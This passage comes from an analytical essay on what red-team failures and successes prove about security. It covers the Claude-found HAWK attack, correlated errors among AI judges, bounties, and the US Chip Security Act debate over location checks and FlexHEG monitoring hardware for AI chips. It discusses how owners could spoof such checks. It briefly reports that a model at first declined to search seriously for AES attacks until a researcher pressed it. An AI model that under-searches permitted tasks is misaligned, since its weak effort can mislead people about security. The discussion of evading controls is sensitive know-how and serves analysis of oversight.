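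P(*F* | *N*) / P(¬*F* | *N*) = [P(*F*) / P(¬*F*)] × [P(*N* | *F*) / P(*N* | ¬*F*)].

If there is no flaw, the team is certain to find nothing, so P(*N* | ¬*F*) = 1. Let *d* be the team's chance of finding a flaw if there is one. Then P(*N* | *F*) = 1 − *d*, and a failed attack multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*.

Suppose we start from even odds (1 to 1) that a mechanism has a serious flaw:

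- A team with a 30% chance of finding it fails. The odds are now 0.7 to 1, so the probability of a flaw is 0.7/1.7, or 41%.
- A team with a 90% chance fails instead. The odds are 0.1 to 1, and the probability is 9%.
- Five independent 30% teams fail. The odds are 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.17 to 1, and the probability is about 14%.

So one very good team is worth more than five mediocre ones.

A builder's own functional test provides almost no evidence that a design is secure. A chip responds to a landmark just as promptly whether or not its owner could extract the signing key. If a flawed design and a sound one would both pass, a 50% probability that the design is sound stays at 50% however often the builder repeats the test. A long run of perfect scores shows only that accidental failures are rare.

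The starting odds matter too. A sceptic who begins 90% sure that there is a flaw (odds of 9 to 1) is still 47% sure after the team with a 90% chance of finding any flaw fails. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough base rate. It collects 183 designs from four US competitions to choose cryptographic standards, nearly all of them losing entries, and 47 (26%) have known practical breaks. Winners presumably do better, but some of the designs without known breaks may have flaws that nobody has looked for, and the figure doesn't cover physical attacks by a chip's owner.

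### Teams that miss the same flaws

Multiplying the five teams' chances assumes that each team still has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that the others missed. If the teams all learned the same methods, that assumption is wrong, because the first team's failure suggests that those methods don't reveal the flaw.

For example, suppose half of all possible flaws are of a kind that each team has a 60% chance of finding, and the other half are invisible to all of them. Each team still has a 30% chance overall. But the chance that all five miss is now

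0.5 × 0.4<sup>5</sup> + 0.5 ≈ 0.505,

which leaves a 34% probability of a flaw instead of 14%. A thousand such teams would leave 33%. One more team with a different method, which had a 60% chance of finding the flaws invisible to the first five, would bring the figure down to 17%.

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. According to a summary in University of Washington course notes, separate teams often made similar errors, so extra versions may add some reliability but don't multiply it.

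AI models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. The ten therefore provided about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

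Fluri and colleagues' results show a similar pattern in looking for flaws, which is a different task from judging. They gave five leading models 49 schemes with known practical breaks, and each model broke between 32 and 42 of them. If the models' failures were independent, we would expect all five to miss about 0.04 of the 49 schemes and all five to break about 11 or 12. In fact, all five missed three and all five broke 24. Some schemes are harder to break than others, and every searcher tends to fail on the hard ones.

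### The HAWK case

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Its designers took a new mathematical approach to get short signatures and fast signing. In July 2023, NIST accepted HAWK among the first candidates in its competition for additional signature standards. In December 2025, Liu encouraged people on NIST's behalf to attack the candidates (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). HAWK was one of nine candidates that reached the third round in May 2026. Anthropic describes this record as two rounds of expert review over two years, though it is closer to three years counting from July 2023.

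Several researchers came close to breaking HAWK. In 2024 a team broke one of its original security assumptions, and the designers amended it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew of a certain kind of hidden symmetry could cut the scheme's security, measured in bits, at least in half. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers. The two wrote that their result did not affect HAWK's security and gave some confidence in the amended assumption.

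In June 2026 a third team published what looked like a far more damaging attack, which depended on four unproven assumptions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending about two days trying to implement it with help from AI models. The experiments pointed to a problem with one of the assumptions, and members of the team later accepted that the assumption was invalid.

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published a successful attack that a Claude model had found while working with one researcher. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees. One of the model's agents rejected the key idea too early, but a second found a way to make it work.

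The attacker needs only the public key, which anyone can obtain. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give the estimated costs for the two versions proposed for real use, and Anthropic gives those for a smaller version that the designers had published as a practice target:

| Version | Intended for | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
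| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-256 | Practice attacks | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> |
| HAWK-512 | Real use | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> |
| HAWK-1024 | Real use | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> |

(The first row uses a different measure of cost from the other two.)

Anthropic recovered working keys only for the practice version, which took a few hours on one server. Even 2<sup>108</sup> operations are far more than anyone can currently perform. The attack therefore showed that HAWK's keys are weaker than the designers had estimated, but it did not show that anyone can currently forge a HAWK signature at the proposed sizes.

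The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), they reasoned that they could restore its strength, for example by doubling its parameters, but that it would then no longer be competitive. They had time to assess the attack before then, because Anthropic had shared it with them in June.

How badly this reflects on expert review is debatable. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the HAWK designer Léo Ducas thinks that three or four earlier attacks came very close and that finding the right direction was harder than the final step. Van Gent believes only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later that week, although knowing that an attack existed may have helped. On this account, review was working and the model found the attack first. But the cryptographer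 Matthew Green observes on Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. He argues that too few people have analysed problems of this kind for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

People should probably have worried more about the near misses. Researchers are more likely to come close to a working attack when one exists, so a near miss can raise the probability of a flaw even though the attack failed.

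### Past survival and new tests

If AI makes it much easier to search for flaws, a design's past survival is weaker evidence that it is secure. Suppose people thought a design was as likely as not to have a serious flaw, and that two years of expert review had a 90% chance of finding one if it existed. If the review found nothing, the probability of a flaw would fall to 9%. If HAWK persuades them that the review's chance was closer to 60%, the same result lowers the probability only to 29%.

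One scheme is weak evidence for such a large revision. Anthropic's model also attacked AES, the encryption standard adopted in 2001, which has had far more scrutiny. The model only sped up an existing attack on a version weakened to seven of the ten rounds, and that attack remains completely impractical. We would expect this result if long scrutiny removes the easier flaws.

Cheaper search also changes who can attack. A shell company probably could not break a scheme that the world's specialists had failed to break, because it could not hire anyone better. With $100,000 to spend on a capable model, it may be able to. In the earlier smuggling example, cutting the cost of developing the attack from $1 million to $100,000 would lower the break-even point from 334 chips to 34.

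The same models make new tests more informative. The best one in *CryptanalysisBench* broke 42 of the 49 schemes with known breaks, or 86%. If it had the same chance of finding an unknown flaw, a failed search would lower a 50% chance that a scheme is flawed to 12.5%. The real drop is probably smaller, because the models may have remembered some of the published attacks, and flaws that humans have already found are likely to be easier than the ones they missed. Nobody knows how many flaws the models missed in the 142 schemes for which Fluri and colleagues knew of no attack fast enough to test. The five models together broke 14 of these at full strength, but only two because of a flaw in the design itself. Most of the others had errors in their code.

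A failed search is also weak evidence that no attack exists if the searcher barely tried. At first Anthropic's model would not seriously attack AES, on the grounds that it was the most studied cipher in existence and had no easy flaws left to find. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for new ideas. If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs, it could have truthfully reported that a leading model found no improvement. Human experts may also not search hard enough, because each assumes that others have already looked.

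Saarinen points out that AI can't find bugs that aren't there, so a design that survives repeated searches by better models should earn more trust. But each search only covers the models available at the time, and a chip's owner can try again with every new one.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chips. Cryptography suits AI search because a program can run a proposed attack and check immediately whether it worked. A model can look for attacks on a chip's software or location protocol in much the same way, but testing an attack on a sealed enclosure takes equipment, spare chips and someone to handle them. AI will probably make software and protocol attacks easy to find before it does the same for attacks on enclosures.

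### What the public record leaves out

Researchers seldom publish failed attacks. If 100 teams attack 100 different mechanisms and five succeed, the public may read only about the five breaks and conclude that such mechanisms always break. Anthropic's two headline results have this limitation, because the company described the strongest attacks it had found but did not list every scheme it tried. *CryptanalysisBench* is more useful for estimating success rates because it also reports failures.

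Researchers tend not to publish failed attacks, so when no attack on a mechanism has been published, many teams may have tried and failed, or none may have tried. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a team has looked for a flaw, and that the team would have a 90% chance of finding one if it existed. The chance that an existing flaw would have been found is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, so the lack of a published attack lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 39%. If we knew that the team had looked, the probability would fall to 9%. If failed attempts were published, we would know whether anyone had tried. The lack of a published attack is even weaker evidence if some of the people who succeed, such as intelligence agencies or smugglers, have reasons to keep quiet.

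Builders choose the conditions of their own tests. A company can hire a *red team* (people who attack a system to find its flaws before real opponents do) but give it only two weeks, no design documents and no permission to open the device. If the team fails, the company can truthfully advertise that professionals could not break the product. The result means little unless the company publishes those limits.

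Attackers have the opposite incentive, since a dramatic break brings them attention and sometimes customers. Anthropic sells access to AI models, so an impressive attack by one of its models is good publicity. It did state clearly that neither result affected any system in use. The Hacker News warned that the practical result was narrower than readers might assume from the names HAWK and AES.

Some claimed attacks are wrong, as the one from June was. The use of Bayes' rule above treats a successful attack as proof of a flaw, which is reasonable only after someone has checked the attack. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running it on the practice version. The model found the AES result in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

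Attackers also prefer interesting or widely used targets. A location check that exists only as a prototype may be neither. If so, it will get little scrutiny before deployment and a lot afterwards, when flaws are harder to fix.

### Cracking contests and bounties

A company that wants evidence of security sometimes offers a prize to anyone who can break its product. Schneier (1998) called contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security", for three reasons:

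1. The rules are usually unfair. Real analysts assume that the attacker knows everything except the secret, whereas many contests conceal the design and define winning narrowly.
2. Nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours, they may all have tried the same things, and some may not be competent.
3. The prizes are poor incentives. At $125 an hour, $10,000 paid for two weeks of a competent analyst's time, and even that was a gamble, because someone else might win.

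In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to decrypt it. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke the cipher repeatedly and agreed that it was badly flawed. The contest had a very low *d*, so the lack of a winner was very weak evidence that FEAL was secure.

Schneier made exceptions for contests that specified the target completely and that researchers already found interesting. He and his colleagues offered $10,000 for the best analysis of their own cipher, Twofish, without defining in advance what would count as winning. A prize like this rewards partial progress, which would have been useful with HAWK.

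Even a fair contest shows only what people could do at the time. In 2023 and 2024 a research institute in the United Arab Emirates offered prizes for breaking graded puzzles based on the McEliece encryption scheme. Contestants had reached the level labelled 83 when the contest closed. In August 2026 Saarinen reported breaking five more, labelled 129 to 252, with an extension of a published attack that came out of experiments with AI. Three of them took less than seven minutes each on a laptop. The method works only for particular settings, and Saarinen does not present it as a break of the standard version of McEliece.

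A bounty for attacks on AI chips could avoid some of these problems. The sponsor would supply full documentation and spare chips, accept partial breaks, and pay selected teams for their time whether or not they succeeded. It would also publish who tried, for how long and with which methods, so that outsiders could judge how much the failed attempts overlapped.

The sponsor could estimate *d* by secretly planting flaws in some of the test chips. If the teams found nine out of ten, the best estimate would be 90%, although with so few flaws the true rate could plausibly be as low as 56%. The teams would probably find a smaller share of the flaws that weren't planted, because somebody has already thought of the planted ones.

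An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence about what an attack would cost. If capable teams know about a $1 million reward for extracting a chip's signing key and trust the sponsor to pay, the lack of a claim suggests that extraction is difficult or expensive. But in the earlier example, a smuggler with 2,400 chips would net $6.2 million, so someone who found an attack might earn more by selling it to the smuggler.

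## How both sides used demonstrations in the dispute over tracking AI chips

The American argument about location checks centres on the Chip Security Act, which Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 on 26 March 2026 to send the bill to the full House, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

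Supporters have since tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that it was one of three chip bills set to go into the Senate's version. The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time. But they were still only measures that committee members wanted in the final package, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act was therefore not yet law in early December 2026.

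People on both sides have made several kinds of argument, which need different evidence:

| Argument | Kind of claim | What one demonstration could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The technology to locate chips exists | Feasibility | A working prototype proves it |
| A tracking mandate may be infeasible | Denial of feasibility | A system that works under the mandate's conditions refutes it |
| Location checks are secure | Security | A successful attack refutes it |
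| Smugglers could fake the readings | Denial of security | A successful attack proves it |
| Location checks would make chips easier to hack | Existence of a flaw in a particular design | A flaw shown in that design proves it |
| Nobody has tested the technology at scale | State of the evidence | Published results from a large fleet refute it |
| Waiting lets smuggling continue | Cost of delay | Nothing |

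### What the bill would require

The text has changed several times. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June would give the Commerce Department up to a year to act. By then it would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export to a foreign country or transfer within one. Despite the name, this need not be anything inside the chip. The options include:

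- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the department considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips;
- ping-based location checks that use trusted landmark servers.

(Here a company makes the attestation, not a chip, and the company must also show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips.)

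The department could require different mechanisms for different regions and buyers. It could, for example, accept a large American cloud company's word about its own data centres and insist on inspections for an unknown reseller.

Because of this flexibility, the case for the bill does not depend entirely on timed signals. If somebody broke every delay-based check, officials could still require inspections. Showing that owners can fake their chips' locations is therefore a reason to choose a different option or combine several, but it does not refute the bill.

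The other options have weaknesses too. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection doesn't depend on legal expertise. Owners who know when the auditors are coming can prepare. In the reported Malaysian case, the smuggler kept 2,400 chips in place just long enough to satisfy the inspectors.

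The bill's central requirement has also changed. In August 2025, a version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The June 2026 version calls for one that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. A prototype could meet the first standard by returning correct readings for a cooperative owner. The second standard is closer to a security claim, because people who divert chips will try to produce false readings.

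Both versions also limit the department to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. There may be no technique that is both feasible by then and reliable against a well-funded shell company. In March the committee dealt with this by adding "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June version instead ties the requirement to what the department recommends after a study. In practice, officials would probably require the best check available without knowing whether it was good enough.

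If the June version became law on 31 December 2026, these would be the latest dates:

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department would do |
| --- | --- |
| 29 July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require |
| 27 September 2027 | Propose regulations |
| 31 December 2027 | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| 31 December 2028 | Report on possible improvements, on new vulnerabilities they might introduce, and on what it would cost to defeat them at scale |
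| 31 December 2030 | Require improvements identified in that report, if it wants to |

According to Rehman, the May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the main requirement. Rehman blames industry pressure for the delay and wants the department to move much faster than the law requires.

The order of these steps is a bigger problem than their length. The cost of defeating a mechanism at scale largely determines whether it will deter anyone, yet officials would not have to estimate that cost until a year after the mechanisms became compulsory. Even then, the estimate would cover methods for improving the checks. The first report must recommend mechanisms that would "effectively detect" smuggling, so its writers could hardly ignore evasion, but the bill does not list the cost of evasion among the report's required topics.

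The March version of the bill would also require companies to tell the Commerce Department if a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip was where it should be. The June version makes this reporting rule optional. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, describes a narrower duty, under which companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

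The difference matters because an owner who delays the replies makes the chip appear far from every landmark, which fails to confirm its location but isn't evidence that it has moved. Under the fund's version, a smuggler could stall indefinitely without triggering a report. The broader rule would trigger one, but at the 2% false-rejection rate from the 2013 internet tests, each round of checks on 100,000 chips with honest owners would produce about 2,000 failures to investigate.

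### What supporters meant by "the technology exists"

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. In May 2025 he told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, said in the same story that "the technology to do it already exists".

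It was reasonable to claim this was feasible, since Nvidia's chips could already sign messages and engineers have long known how to measure network delays. But Foster also told Reuters that lawmakers were now ready to ask chip companies how they would implement the idea. This suggests that in May 2025 the technology was mostly a set of components, and nobody had yet settled how to combine them into something a regulator could use.

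The Action Fund had two further pieces of evidence, the H100 demonstration and a statement by Nvidia that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's statement is good evidence because the company had resisted tighter controls and would have gained from saying the opposite. Together, the two items rebut the claim that location checks can't be built at all. However, "to develop" implies that Nvidia had not yet developed them when it made the statement.

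*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, uses the same evidence to make much stronger claims. The fund calls location verification "proven technology", says it can be deployed at scale, and describes the ping-based version as "secure and widely deployed". The H100 demonstration supports none of these claims, because public accounts of it give no error rates and describe no attempt to cheat.

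"Widely deployed" is also hard to reconcile with the fund's other page, where the fund accuses critics of opposing deployment and then citing the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. Perhaps the fund means that companies have widely deployed the underlying techniques, since it points out that satellite positioning and network delay measurements have been in use for decades. That is true, but satellite positioning is an awkward example because it is cheap to fool.

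The fund also argues that adding location would take little technical change, because chips already send their makers and operators data on temperature and power use. This is a reasonable argument that location reporting is feasible, but the location reading could deserve much less trust than the temperature reading, even if the same software sent both. Data-centre operators want accurate temperature readings because overheating damages their equipment, while a smuggler wants the location reading to be wrong.

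### "Untested" and "infeasible"

Technology and semiconductor trade associations sent a letter opposing the bill. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's summary, they argued that the technology was untested, needed years of further review, and had to be validated "at a global deployment scale" before the bill could take effect. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association similarly called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

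Calling the mechanisms "untested" was fair if it meant that nobody had published tests on a large fleet or against determined opponents. But this doesn't show that the mechanisms are infeasible. Nobody had tried location checks on a million AI chips, and a lack of trials is weak evidence in either direction.

"Potentially infeasible" is also too vague to test. If it means that a chip might be unable to return a timed, signed reply, the H100 demonstration refutes it. But the demonstration is almost irrelevant to whether a worldwide system might cost too much or flag too many honest owners, because it did not involve such a system or, as far as anyone has said, count false alarms. The association could make its objection useful by naming a number, such as the highest false-alarm rate or annual cost per chip that its members could tolerate, so that developers would know what to measure.

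If the association meant that the bill's requirements as a whole might be infeasible, the objection is much weaker, because companies could meet them through audits. Nvidia already sends people to customers' sites after shipment to check that its products are where they should be.

The fund reasonably calls the demand for global validation a Catch-22. No system can be validated at global scale before it operates at that scale, so this condition would block any new technology. But the fund goes too far in treating every call for further study as a delay tactic. A regulator could run the check on 1,000 chips, publish the errors, and then try 10,000 chips in places with worse internet connections. It could also pay people to attack the system at each stage. These tests would produce evidence that the existing prototypes do not provide, without requiring a worldwide launch.

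The trade associations' best technical point was about *air-gapped* data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. A chip inside one can't answer a challenge from a landmark server, which is a counterexample to the claim that ping-based checks could cover every exported chip. The fund replies that operators of such facilities could use audits or company attestations instead.

That reply successfully defends the bill, but not the method. It also gives smugglers an excuse for chips that never answer, because an owner could avoid timed checks by claiming that a data centre was air-gapped. Officials would then need to inspect any facility whose owner claimed this, preferably with little notice. Location checks were supposed to reduce the need for such labour-intensive inspections.

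Supporters also point to the industry's motives. The fund argues that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up, and quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying in effect that they ignore smuggling because it is profitable. This is a good reason to check the industry's claims about feasibility, but it doesn't make them false, and the air-gap objection is equally sound whoever raises it.

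Two other trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association, worry that tracking would make American chips less competitive. The fund replies that officials who can check where chips are will be able to approve more exports. Both are predictions about how buyers and governments will behave, so prototypes and laboratory attacks provide little evidence about either. The June version of the bill would have the Commerce Department assess foreign competition every year and let it waive the requirements if they burden American companies too much.

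### Backdoors and new vulnerabilities

Nvidia's public slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A *backdoor* is a hidden way into a system, and a *kill switch* lets someone disable a device remotely. The fund answers that a ping-based check is neither, because the chip's owner could see the software, and the software could not read the data the chip was working on or turn the chip off. A smuggled chip would keep computing whether or not it reported its location.

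If developers built the check this way, the answer would be right, and Nvidia's objection would apply only to other mechanisms, such as licences that disable a chip when they expire. Nvidia also treats every location check as if it included a kill switch, but the fact that engineers can build one with a kill switch does not mean that every location check has one.

However, the fund overstates what the bill does when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. Under the relevant clause of the June version, nothing in the bill may be read as *directing* the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions or meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban because the department may still be free to require such mechanisms under other powers, and the next few lines preserve its existing enforcement powers.

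Under the same clause, the bill does not direct the department to mandate any location check that needs physical changes to the chip. This calms fears about secret circuitry and makes the checks quicker to introduce. But it also means that the mandate's protection against spoofing depends on how well existing chips protect their signing keys. If a researcher showed that owners could extract those keys cheaply, the obvious remedy would be better-protected hardware, which the bill would not direct anyone to require.

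Giving the owner control involves a similar trade-off. The fund stresses that the software would be "controlled by the chip's owner", and it quotes Nvidia's own view that features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. This reassures an honest customer who fears spying. In export control, though, the owner is the suspect and may be able to alter a check they control. Designers can reduce the conflict by letting owners read the software and switch it off while preventing them from changing what it signs. Switching it off would then at least be noticeable. But publishing the source code would not prove that owners cannot change the signed reply.

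Critics also warn that location checks would introduce new vulnerabilities. This is plausible, since most added software brings some new bugs, but so general a warning applies equally to every update Nvidia releases. The risk depends on the design. A small routine that receives a random number, signs it and returns it gives an attacker little to exploit. A service that lets outside servers install new code on the chip would be much more dangerous. Given a specific design, critics could look for a flaw that lets an outsider read customers' data or stop their work, and demonstrating one would prove the warning correct for that design.

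The fund replies that the checks would use the attestation features already in the chips and so introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". This may well be true of a software update. But the critics are also worried about software, and existing features can become riskier when more parties can use them, so the fund has answered only part of the criticism. Neither the fund nor the critics have tested their claims on a finished product.

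Whether a location check can be fooled is a separate question from whether it makes the chip less safe. The October 2025 attack on GPU attestation is a reason to doubt location reports that depend on attestation, but it is not evidence that adding a location check would expose anyone's data, because the weakness was there already. A location check could be useless against smugglers and harmless to everyone else, or it could be hard to fool and still make the chip less safe.

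Both problems come up when people compare the Chip Security Act with the Clipper chip of the 1990s. Critics say the Act repeats Clipper's mistake. The fund replies that Clipper needed new hardware, could expose private communications and relied on secret algorithms, whereas ping-based checks do none of these things. These differences are real, and they rebut the comparison on privacy.

But the reply doesn't address Blaze's finding that Clipper's users could escape its controls. The equivalent for AI chips would be an owner defeating a chip's location report while keeping its computing power. This is a stronger argument for critics who cite Clipper as a warning, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone has built a backdoor.

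### Nvidia's software and Foster's account

Nvidia itself weakened the argument that tracking chips is infeasible, though it did not address the security claim. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, the optional software that can help show which country a chip is in. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia confirmed this ability to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

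Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports on an interview with Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. Foster said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that they could technically implement the bill's location requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but when the subject came up their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

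Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has publicly described the conversations. His account is still probably broadly right, because it fits what Nvidia had already said about feasibility and the software it was already offering. But it adds less than it seems to, because "this" could refer to anything from a full system of timed signals to one of the bill's easier options. Even on the most generous reading, Nvidia's engineers said only that they could build the check, and there is no sign that Foster asked them whether a smuggler could fool it. He said he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

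The account also does not show that the Semiconductor Industry Association was dishonest. Nvidia is a member, but the association also represents companies whose chips may lack the same signing features. Smaller designers could therefore find tracking harder to implement than Nvidia does.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a verified licence before they can connect. He told Reuters in 2025 that such controls would be more complex than location checks. They would also revive the kill-switch objection, and the replies about ping-based checks do not answer this form of it, because a chip without a valid licence could not do its normal work.

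Nvidia changed its policy on 30 November, less than three weeks after the interview, announcing that it would require Fleet Intelligence for *neoclouds* (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers will use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The company said it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Bloomberg described the wider programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

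Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about smuggling. When the company was resisting a mandate, admitting that tracking was feasible went against its interests, so the admission deserved extra weight. But by then lawmakers were demanding to know what it was doing about smuggling, which gave it a reason to make its software sound effective. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes him as having said earlier that there was "no evidence" of diversion, though a company that doesn't check where its chips go would be unlikely to find much.

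The figure of 100,000 GPUs makes it hard to call the technology entirely untested, since Nvidia has evidently got the software running on many chips in real data centres. But the announcement doesn't give an error rate or the number of chips whose reported location has been checked against the true one. Until the new requirement takes effect, the chips running the software belong largely to customers who chose to install it. Smugglers are unlikely to be among them, so even a perfect record would reveal little about evasion.

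Making the software compulsory will be a more informative trial than any of the prototypes because it will bring in some companies that have a reason to cheat. The rule applies only to companies that rent out chips, so it will still miss buyers who say they want the chips for their own use. CSET and Tavenner cite an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in two years, over four times the number that Fleet Intelligence now covers.

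Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment, so it could use the visits to check its software's location readings. If it chose some sites at random, gave little notice, and published how often inspectors failed to find a chip where the software had reported it, Congress would have evidence about what real owners do. The visits would have to include chips that had stopped reporting, because an owner who wants to hide a chip's location may find it easier to claim a network fault than to fake the location.

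## Demonstrations meant to convince a rival state

Nvidia can check on its customers partly because it designs the chips and can refuse to sell them more. Two rival governments that agreed to limit AI development would find it harder to check on each other. Each would lawfully own its chips, keep them in its own buildings and have national laboratories that could attack them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a state cheating in secret might assign hundreds of people to such attacks, and that one openly breaking an agreement might assign thousands.

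The state under inspection (the *host*) would also have reasons to fear the monitoring device. It might leak secrets to the other side, or contain hidden sabotage that introduces small errors into the host's AI development. So the device has to satisfy two security claims:

- The inspecting state needs to know that the host cannot make the device give a false report.
- The host needs to know that the device reveals nothing beyond the agreed report and does no damage.

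Inspectors will suspect that a device supplied by the host is rigged, and the host will suspect that a device supplied by the inspectors is used for spying.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) notes that the H100 has a private key but that it is "unclear how well-secured this is". It judges that existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, partly because they do not seem to have been tested extremely rigorously. This judgement is based on missing evidence rather than a successful attack. The physical attack of October 2025 makes it more plausible but does not prove it.

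The same report estimates that more secure chips would take at least two years. Some of that time would be spent convincing both sides that nobody had planted a backdoor.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

The most ambitious design for this job is the *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee*, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a simpler chip called a *guarantee processor*, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. In outline:

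1. The guarantee processor monitors the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip.
2. It exchanges signed records with the guarantee processors on other chips, because a large training run uses thousands of them.
3. It signs a short statement, such as "training this model took fewer than *X* operations", without revealing the exact number or the developer's methods.
4. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the signing key. The circuit could also permanently disable the AI chip.

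The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking large training runs unless several governments approve. Tamper evidence may be enough to verify what a chip has done. But enforcing rules on a state that openly breaks the agreement requires a stronger enclosure, one that disables the chip before the state can bypass the rules.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some variant of this is feasible, but admits that "early versions may need to compromise on security". Their physical protection might consist mainly of locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. In April 2025, most of the system was still a design:

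| Part | What existed | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enclosure | Sealed enclosures for small cryptographic processors | Adapting them to AI chips that give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and attacking the result |
| Guarantee processor | Open-source security chips, programmable network cards and a prototype that measures power use | 10 to 40 person-years to design a suitable processor, which others would then have to attack |
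| Record of computations | Related software tools | About 24 person-years of development |
| Automatic rule checks | Proposed methods | At least 4 person-years for basic rules and 10 more for complex ones |

Petrie and Aarne report that four cryptographic devices held the top rating under the relevant US standard, and that nobody had publicly broken them. They still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they could not estimate the cost per device.

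Maintenance is another problem, and a demonstration on one chip would probably not reveal it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians have to open enclosures regularly, a dishonest host can disguise tampering as repairs.

Petrie and Aarne proposed a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million and wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. Meeting that target now looks unlikely. In April 2026 Ansari still thought hardware-based location checks with strong tamper resistance needed research and development. Since the 2025 papers, nobody appears to have published results from testing a complete FlexHEG device or from a serious attack on one.

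The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple originally proposed that chips enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves, so no authority would need to know where they were. The 2025 papers relaxed this requirement, partly because it would take almost flawless hardware and software, and nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it had been widely used. Early versions would therefore need occasional physical inspections.

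### Guarding against hidden backdoors

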